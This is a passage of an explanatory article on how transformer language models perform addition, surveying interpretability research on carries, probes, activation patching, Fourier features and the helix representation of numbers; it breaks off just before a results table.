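# How language models do arithmetic, and whether explaining it helped to improve it

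## How a language model reads and adds numbers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all such models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. They learn what arithmetic skill they have from training, without anyone programming it into them. When a model completes "457 + 545 =" without writing out any working, it uses the same network that completes an English sentence. In recent years, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, have examined how these models add. Engineers, meanwhile, have improved models' arithmetic by changing how the models receive and write numbers. Judging whether the interpretability research contributed to these improvements requires some knowledge of both.

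### From text to logits

Before a model receives a prompt such as 457 + 545 =, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. The split depends on the model. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B give every digit its own token, whereas Llama-3-8B usually treats a three-digit number as one token, according to *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025). With single-digit tokens, and ignoring spaces, the prompt becomes eight tokens: 4, 5, 7, +, 5, 4, 5, =.

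The model then turns each token into a vector by looking it up in an embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a token's embedding, a list of some thousands of numbers. The row for "4" is the same whether the 4 stands for four hundred, as in 457, or for forty, as in 545. Information about place value has to come from the surrounding tokens and from the positional embedding, a signal that encodes where a token is in the sequence.

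From here on the model only adds to these vectors. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at each layer *l* as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + fˡ

where h is the vector at one token position, a is the output of the attention heads and f the output of the MLP layer. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions: it scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up material from those positions in proportion. An MLP layer works on a single position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by another. So if the 4 of 457 and the 5 of 545 are to meet, attention has to bring them to the same place.

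After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (here the "=") by an unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The correct answer is 1002, so "1" should have the highest logit. The model appends the "1" to the text and runs again for the next digit.

### Why the leading digit is awkward

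On paper, people add from the right. To add 457 and 545, you start with 7 + 5 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. The middle column is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The left column is 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, which makes the answer 1002. A language model writes the answer from the left, so it has to produce the first 1 before it has written any of these steps. The left and middle columns each add to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the last column produces a carry. If 545 is replaced with 542, the last column also adds to 9, nothing is carried, and the answer is 999. Changing the last digit of one number has changed both the first digit of the answer and its length.

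*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this dependence as a quantity called the carry potential. For any position in the answer, the potential is the total of the column sums to its right, with the nearest divided by 10, the next by 100 and so on. Its whole-number part is the incoming carry. For the thousands place of 457 + 545, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 1.002, which rounds down to a carry of 1. For 457 + 542 it is only 0.003 lower, at 0.999, which rounds down to 0. Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates the potential with some noise and then rounds it, which would explain why errors are so often off by exactly one. As evidence, they report that when the model Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its wrong answers clustered where the potential was close to a whole number.

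Baeumel and colleagues argue that the model uses a cruder method, estimating the carry from the next column alone. When two numbers are added, that column determines the carry unless its digits sum to exactly 9, in which case the model can only guess. They calculate that this rule would get the first digit of three-digit sums right 97.4% of the time. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma's measured accuracy was 97.1% and Mistral's was 94.6%. The match is looser than it seems, because the calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely. Random digits add to 9 in ten of every hundred pairs, which would put the prediction nearer 95%. Better evidence comes from problems designed to test the rule. Both models did well when the next column determined the carry and worse when it added to 9, even in sums such as 256 + 142 that involve no carry.

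### Three failures that look alike

At least three problems can cause a language model to add incorrectly, so a wrong sum alone is not enough to identify the cause. The fixes that engineers later devised do not all address the same one.

One difficulty is alignment. The model must add hundreds to hundreds and tens to tens, but nothing in a digit's embedding marks its place value. When each digit is a token, the two tens digits are four tokens apart in 457 + 545 but three apart in 457 + 45. With three-digit tokens, the answer can be misaligned with the numbers being added. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left splits 1002, the sum of 457 and 545, into 100 and 2, so the first answer token covers thousands to tens while each operand's token covers hundreds to units. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) measured the effect in a GPT-3.5 model from March 2023, using sums of seven-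 to nine-digit numbers. The model got about 94% right when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% when it was longer than both. Accuracy showed no trend with the number of carries, so misalignment is the more likely cause of the errors in that model.

Even with the columns lined up, a model must work out the carries before it can write the leading digit. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in small two-layer models, the first layer mostly added digits in the same position, while the second worked out which positions needed a carried 1 and applied it. How hard the carrying is depends on the order in which the model writes the digits. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that a model writing the last digit first needs only the two digits in each column and the carry from the step before. A model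 writing the first digit first may need every digit of both numbers, and it has only a fixed number of layers to combine them.

A model may add flawlessly at the lengths it trained on but fail on longer numbers. Success on longer numbers is called length generalization. Longer numbers put digits at positions and distances that did not occur in training, and they allow longer chains of carries. Baeumel and colleagues tested a different extension, adding more numbers. They kept the numbers at three digits, raised the count from two to eleven, and saw accuracy fall steeply in Mistral, Gemma and Llama-3. With four numbers the carry can be as large as 3, so a single column determines the carry less often.

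### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Baeumel and colleagues trained probes on the vector from which Gemma and Mistral produce the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes recovered the hundreds digit well, but their accuracy on the units digit was below 24% at every layer. This fits the idea that these models make little use of the units column when they produce the hundreds digit. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it.

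That gap occurs in arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found that probes could decode the correct answer to three-digit additions whether or not the model gave it. Wen and colleagues found the same in the final layer of Qwen3-4B, where they could decode both the correct digit and the model's wrong digit from one vector. Only the conversion to logits follows that layer, and it gave the wrong digit a higher score. A vector can hold information in a direction that later steps don't use, or a stronger signal can outweigh that information. A probe may also compute part of the sum itself, if the vector holds the column sum and the carry separately.

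The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens would lead if the model stopped there. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used it on prompts such as 306 + 136 in GPT-NeoX-20B. Number tokens gained probability from about layer 9, but the correct result began to climb only around layers 35 to 40, with a last sharp rise in the final layer, 44. The lens shows only what already resembles an output token. In 64% of their queries, only one of the two operands surfaced as a top prediction. Since the model needs both to add, the other must have been present in a form that the lens could not show. For this reason, *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), which looks for the intermediate 9 in 2 + 3 × 3, pairs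 the lens with a probe.

Probes and the logit lens both yield correlations, as Rai and colleagues stress. Finding out what causes an answer requires changing something inside the model. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, noise or an average, and measures how much performance drops. A large drop suggests that the component is necessary, but it may also mean that the replacement was unlike anything that occurred in training. For example, Rai and colleagues note that if a component's outputs lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which is not on the circle. This matters for arithmetic because some accounts hold that models represent numbers as waves, and therefore as points on circles.

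*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of replacement matters. It studied sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Through the first 15 of 32 layers, it replaced each token's vector with its average over other sums that had the same token in the same place. It then let the last position collect information from the others in just two layers. The stripped-down model kept 99.5% of the answers that the full model got right. Simpler replacements, such as copying the original embedding forward, ruined performance when used across that many layers. Anyone who had tried only those would have wrongly concluded that operands were being exchanged between positions in the early layers.

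Activation patching replaces an internal vector instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a vector from the first run into the second, and check whether the output moves towards the first prompt's answer. If it does, that vector is enough to shift the result. The method shows where a computation happens but not how it works, and the findings depend on how the two prompts differ.

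### An early causal trace

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied this method to arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They believed their work was the first attempt to connect mechanistic interpretability with mathematical reasoning in transformers. They mainly studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 that answered 69.3% of their addition questions correctly. They kept operands and results between 1 and 300 so that each number was a single token.

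They posed two questions that differed only in their operands, with results r and r′. They stored the output of one attention or MLP module during the first question, inserted it at the same point during the second, and computed an indirect effect:

IE = ½ [ (Q(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − Q(r′)) / Q(r′) ]

Here P is the probability that the model gives a result before the swap, and Q is the probability after it. The effect is large when the inserted output makes r′ less likely and r more likely. The effect stood out in three places: the first MLP layer at the operands, and attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20, both at the last token.

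A swap could have an effect because the module carries the operands or because it carries the result. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of problems that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The attention effects kept much the same shape, but the late MLP layers' share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic measure) fell from 40.2% to 4.4% at the last token. This suggests that attention brings the operands to the end of the prompt, where the late MLP layers put the result into the residual stream. Those layers contributed only 4.2% when GPT-J answered factual questions, so the model does not show this pattern on every task.

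This picture has held up reasonably well. Mamidanna and colleagues also found that the decisive computation happens at the last token, in a much more accurate model. But the 2023 study did not separate the attention heads within each layer, and it did not explain how the late MLP layers turn 25 and 7 into 32. The later accounts of waves, helices and heuristics are attempts to explain this step.

Stolfo and colleagues also hoped that such findings might guide more targeted training, or help to correct a model's answers as it produces them. Language models have since improved at arithmetic, but that alone does not show that the explanations helped. A fix may precede the explanation of why it works, follow from an explanation, or arise independently of one. Publication dates can rule out some influences, but they cannot show that a later fix drew on an earlier explanation. Evidence for that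 has to come from what the fix's inventors cited and the reasons they gave.

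## Fourier features: numbers represented as waves

According to one account, a language model represents each number as a set of waves with different periods and adds two numbers by shifting their waves. Researchers call these waves Fourier features, after Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks signals down into waves.

A wave that repeats every ten numbers can be represented as a circle with ten positions, 36° apart. The number 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. This is the correct units digit of 7 + 8 = 15, but the tens digit is lost because 5, 15 and 25 share the same position. A network that adds ordinary numbers this way needs other information to recover the size of the answer.

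### A small network that adds angles

The best-understood example comes from modular addition, where losing the ten does no harm because the answer is only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each prompt had three tokens, a, b and "=", and the training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

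By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues reconstructed the calculation. The embedding matrix turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. The attention and MLP layers then combine the waves for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

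The results are the coordinates of the summed angle. Finally, the output matrices give every candidate answer c a logit that adds up, over the frequencies, terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine peaks when its angle is zero, so every term is largest when c is the correct remainder. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the highest-scoring wrong answers would get cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so waves of several frequencies (five in this network) all reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

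The network's answers depend almost entirely on waves at these five frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 MLP neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss (the measure of error that training minimizes) by 70%.

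The analysis also explained why the network generalized late in training. It soon got every training example right, but it failed on unseen pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network both with only the five frequencies and without them. They found that the wave-based circuit had formed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

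### Clock or Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* and argued that networks also find others. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a's coordinates by b's. Attention can do this because its weights depend on some tokens and multiply the values it takes from others. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention to weight all tokens equally.

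A network with fixed attention can only average the two points on the circle, but the average is enough to find their modular sum. On a clock face, 4 + 6 and 10 + 12 both come to 10. The midpoint between 4 and 6 lies towards 5, and the midpoint between 10 and 12 lies towards 11, directly opposite. All pairs with the same modular sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because it cuts the inside of the circle into slices.

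In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)].

The MLP layer then doubles the angle, which makes opposite directions coincide. It can do so without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and simple neurons that output zero for negative inputs can build absolute values. The logit for a candidate c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

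This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two numbers. The factor falls to zero when they sit on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the pairs have different sums. Using several circles reduces the problem. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one of the Pizza networks to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three.

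For each circle in that network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues also varied the mix of fixed and learned attention, and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the learned share rose. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the Pizza's doubling of the angle by running the MLP layer on every possible input, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how.

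Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind. Both sets of inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. They conclude that the pure Clock form does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds that both kinds of network narrow down the answer in the same way. Neurons that share a frequency favour a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the sets for different frequencies overlap at the correct one. The measurements by Zhong and colleagues still show a difference of degree, since the distance between the two numbers affected the correct answer's logit strongly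 in the Pizza network and only weakly in the Clock network. The studies disagree about the middle of the calculation, but all find that the networks put numbers on circles and produce wave-shaped logits.

Another result from Zhong and colleagues is a better reason for caution about larger models. Their task suits circles perfectly, but by their strict test only about 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves.

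### Waves in a pre-trained model

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic structure in a language model that does ordinary addition, which does not wrap around and so offers no obvious reason to use circles. The model was GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93." The operands went up to 260 because the tokenizer has a single token for every number up to 520, the largest possible sum. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

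With the logit lens, Zhou and colleagues saw the model close in on its answers. Between layers 20 and 30 its leading candidate was rarely correct but often within 10 of the right number. They then applied the unembedding matrix to the output of each attention and MLP module separately, to see how much each one added to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520. In numerical order, these contributions form a curve, and a Fourier transform splits the curve into waves. The k-th wave repeats every 520/k numbers. Among the short-period waves, most were close to zero, and those that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (A period of 2.5 fits twice into 5, so on whole numbers that wave, too, depends only on the remainder after division by 5.)

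For 15 + 93, the MLP module in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. The attention module in layer 40 raised the logits of numbers with the same remainders as the answer, 108, when divided by 5 and by 10. Many modules, mostly MLPs, also raised the logits of numbers near 108. The table below shows how such contributions combine, using four waves that all peak at 108. The waves have equal weight for simplicity, although the real weights differ.

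| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.99 |
| 103 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 107 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 110 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.99 |

The short waves easily rule out 107, the closest wrong answer in the table, but they do not distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. Only the long wave does, and in this simplified version only by a very small margin. GPT-2-XL has several strong long-period waves, and the five largest waves in its final logits were together enough to rank 108 first.

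Zhou and colleagues tested single waves by removing all the others from the modules' outputs. With only the period-2 wave, the model still identified whether the sum was odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, it missed the exact sum on more than 96% of questions, though its guesses clustered around the correct answer. A long wave changes so little from one number to the next that the model would have to place its peak very precisely to get the exact sum, unless shorter waves determine the last digit.

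### Filtering out the waves

Zhou and colleagues built filters to find out which modules supply which waves. The filters remove chosen periods from a module's output while changing the output as little as possible. They set the boundary between short and long periods at 10.4, so that 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 all counted as short. The full model's accuracy was 99.74%, and its accuracy with the filters was as follows:

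| Modules filtered | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Attention and MLP | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors matched the proposed roles of the waves. Without long periods in the MLP modules, the model kept the units digit right but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without short periods in the attention modules, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP modules mainly use long periods to estimate the size of the answer, while attention modules mainly use short periods to pin down the exact number. (One sentence in their paper swaps the roles of long and short periods, but the abstract and the results support the version given here.)

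The filters give strong evidence that the model needs both kinds of wave, but weaker evidence for the division of labour between attention and MLP modules. Removing short periods from both types of module did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLP modules must also help with the exact number. Attention in GPT-J carries the operands to the last token. If attention in GPT-2-XL does the same, and carries them as waves, then filtering its output could cause the drop from 99.74% to 78.36% by removing operands that later layers need. The drop would then show that short waves pass through attention, but would not establish that attention does the addition.

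Zhou and colleagues also looked at models without fine-tuning. They gave GPT-J and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) four worked examples in the prompt and found peaks at similar periods in the models' logits. They could not look inside GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, so they examined the wrong answers. Every wrong answer from the two GPT models was off by a multiple of 10, as were 87% of those from PaLM-2. They rightly treat this only as grounds for a hypothesis, because a model that added column by column and made a mistake in the tens column would also be off by a multiple of 10.

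### What pre-training contributes

The waves in GPT-2-XL were present before it was trained on any addition questions. Its embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 520 had peaks at the same periods, and so did the embeddings of other pre-trained models. To test whether the waves matter, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions alone, from random starting weights. This version had no peaks in its embeddings or logits. It reached 94.44% accuracy and all its predictions were within 2 of the right answer, so it had learned to estimate the sum but not to get the last digit right reliably.

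The clearest comparison used GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained from scratch, it averaged 53.95% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it pre-trained number embeddings, froze them, and trained all the other layers from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100% in each of five runs, and training took much less time. This shows that good number embeddings can allow a model to succeed where it would otherwise fail, but not that the waves in particular were responsible, because the researchers transplanted the whole embeddings, including anything else they contain. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training could deliberately encourage Fourier features, and several of them later returned to the idea with FoNE, an embedding built from sines and cosines.

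### When a wave is not a usable feature

The same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin revised part of this picture in *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They found peaks, which they call spikes, at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including large transformers such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and word embeddings that predate large language models. The same spikes appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. This is probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than neighbouring numbers, so the count rises every five or ten numbers.

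A spike might therefore reflect nothing more than how common each number is. To check, Fu and colleagues trained models of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with a tokenizer that gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by T, written n mod T, from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

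κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

κ, expressed as a percentage, is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe. For the transformer, the probes scored 96 on odd versus even and 85 on the last digit. For Gated DeltaNet, a more recent recurrent network, they scored 95 and 78. For the raw frequency counts and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, they stayed at chance on every remainder, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

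Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, for N numbers in all, with N a multiple of T. Its Fourier component at frequency ν is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πiνn),

and the total power at period T, including the shorter waves that fit into it exactly, is

Φ_T = ‖F_(1/T)‖² + ‖F_(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F_((T−1)/T)‖².

Their theorem has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can identify n mod T better than chance.
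- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier is more than 1/T + ε accurate.

A probe can read a number's remainder only if there is power at the matching period, but no amount of power guarantees that it can, because Φ_T measures only how far apart the group averages are. For T = 10, each group contains the numbers that share a last digit. A hundred numbers below 1,000 end in 8, and if their embeddings share even a slight shift, it shows up in their average. But a probe has to classify each number separately, and it fails if the numbers within a group are scattered much more widely than the groups are separated.

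A simple case of the construction in their proof places each number on a line at its own value, so that e(n) = n. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, those ending in 0 average 495 and those ending in 9 average 504. Because these averages differ, Φ₁₀ is greater than zero. But a linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Every long interval contains all ten last digits almost equally often, so the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%.

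Fu and colleagues compared the two effects using a standard measure of separability, the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B, where S_B describes the spread between the group averages and S_W the spread within the groups. At period 10, the LSTM's value was about a hundredth of the transformer's, even though the LSTM had greater power. When they added residual connections to the LSTM, which let each layer add to a running total as in a transformer, its κ rose to 85 for odd versus even and 39 for the last digit.

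Fu and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including the work on modular addition and their own on GPT-2-XL, for inferring modular structure from spikes. The criticism applies to only part of the evidence, because both studies also removed waves and measured the damage, which a by-product of number frequencies would not explain. GPT-2-XL also passes the new test, with κ above 98 for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. So do the seven other pre-trained models that Fu and colleagues probed, the largest with 671 billion parameters. But a spectrum alone is not enough to conclude that a model can use the structure it shows.

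### Where the usable features come from

Fu and colleagues next altered the training text to find out what in it leads a transformer to learn a number's last digit. The spikes barely changed in any of the altered versions, but the probes' scores varied widely.

| Change to the training data | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into 64-token windows | 72.0 |
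| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Text cut into 8-token windows | 51.7 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into 2-token windows | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | Chance |

The surrounding words supply much of the information. When the model could see only one number at a time, it had only words to learn from, and κ still reached 45. Seeing several numbers together added more information, as did longer stretches of text. Random redrawing left only the frequencies, which were enough to produce spikes but not readable digits. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also mattered. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimizer, and 72.1 with the more established AdamW.

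These differences carried over to arithmetic. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that readable digits help, but redrawing the numbers also removed everything else the text could have taught the model about them.

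Models can also develop Fourier features without training on text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, from random starting weights, and the outcome depended on the tokenizer. In one set of runs, the operands had up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into chunks of up to three. These models developed sharp spikes in the spectrum, and probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. In the other set, every operand and sum was below 1,000 and so fitted into one token. The same probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random seed. Of the two runs with AdamW in this set, one eventually learned to add unseen pairs and the other never did.

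Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the calculation that each setting demands. Consider 123,700 + 456,800 = 580,500, with three digits to a token. The last tokens add up to 700 + 800 = 1,500, but the model must output 500 and carry 1. The first output token is then 123 + 456 + 1 = 580. In general, each output token satisfies

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where γᵢ is the incoming carry, 0 or 1. Splitting numbers into chunks thus turns ordinary addition into a series of modular additions, the task for which small networks build circles. Since 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10, waves with those periods are useful at every position. When all the sums stay below 1,000 nothing wraps around, so the training data give the model no particular reason to learn any period.

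A comparison on six-digit addition also supports this explanation. A tokenizer with three-digit chunks led to periodic features, while one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token did not. This explains why GPT-2-XL developed no waves when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch, since all their operands and sums were single tokens. When numbers span several tokens, training on addition alone is enough to produce waves, without the pre-training that they had concluded was crucial.

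The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. Fu and colleagues trained models to add six-digit numbers in three bases. Probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the base 10 model, and after division by 3, 5 and 15 from the base 15 model. The base 16 model had peaks at arbitrary frequencies, and its probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a model to split a problem modulo 10 into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5. For example, 8 is the only digit that is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Fifteen splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 cannot be split this way. The theorem explains why base 10 and base 15 lead to those periods, but it cannot fully explain the failure in base 16, because the network of Nanda and colleagues learned a clean set of waves for modulus 113,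 which is prime and does not split either.

### Steering a larger model with waves

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses such waves by changing them during a calculation. They trained probes on prompts of the form "a+b=" to find the directions in the residual stream that hold the sine and cosine of the sum at various periods. They then used these directions on questions about months, weekdays and hours, which were not in the probes' training data.

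The model adds months in base 10 rather than on a circle with 12 positions, even though months repeat every 12. When asked which month is six months after August, it appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and only later convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the residual stream from such a question into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. They could also overwrite the sum. For example, if the question asks which month is four months after March, setting the waves to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. Across their tests, such changes shifted the answers as predicted.

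Sometimes the copied sum came out as 114 instead of 14. We would expect this error if the model stored the answer as waves. The probes recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point in each wave's cycle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit for questions about months or hours because it never needs that digit to answer them.

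Feucht and colleagues also found evidence about which modules do the adding in Llama-3.1-8B. They could swap either operand separately just before the MLP in layer 18, but no longer cleanly just after it, where the combined result appeared. They identified 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that fall into groups, each computing the sum for one period. So an MLP performs the modular additions in this model, whereas Zhou and colleagues had assigned them mainly to attention in GPT-2-XL. The two models may differ, but the result also fits the reading in which attention delivers the operands as waves and an MLP combines them.

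The steering worked with the waves amplified to ten times their natural strength. Feucht and colleagues take the need for this amplification as a sign that the waves alone may not fully override later computation. Something else in the residual stream may also carry the sum. One candidate, from the helix account, is a linear component that tracks a number's size alongside the circles.

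## The helix account of addition

According to the helix account, a language model represents a number with several circles and a straight line. The circles record the number's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the line tracks its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed this in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (February 2025) and argued that models add by turning the circles, as in the Clock algorithm. A helix is the path of a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily in one direction, like a spiral staircase.

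The study tested three models trained on general text, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Most of the detailed work was on GPT-J, because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's.

### The formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360, taken after the first layer. A Fourier transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, much as Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2-XL. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For numbers up to 99, the position along the first of these directions rose almost in a straight line with the number's size. They combined the two findings in one formula:

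helix(a) = C·B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. C is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in the residual stream, and B(a) sets how far to move along each one. The researchers found C by linear regression at each layer. An ordinary helix has one circle, whereas here four circles share one line. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so in practice eight values do the work.)

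The researchers chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because of the peaks. They were more cautious about long periods, and chose 100 partly because the wave with that period was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, but they kept that period because later tests showed that it affected the model's answers.

The table shows how the components would add 47 and 38.

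| Component | 47 | 38 | Total | What the total implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | It ends in 85 |
| Line | 47 | 38 | 85 | It is about 85 |

The line separates 85 from 185, which have the same position on every circle. But adding with the line alone would require great precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit), and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, the result was closest to the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the circles protect the model against such small errors.

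### Testing the fit

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum a′ + b and replaced the vector at the first operand with the formula's approximation of the vector for a. They then measured how much the logit of the answer to a + b rose, on average, over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums the model could do.

They compared the helix with the real vector for a and with three other approximations. One used the top nine PCA directions, one used the circles without the line, and one used powers of a up to the ninth. They also tried five tasks with a single unknown operand. The table gives the largest rise in the logit at any layer.

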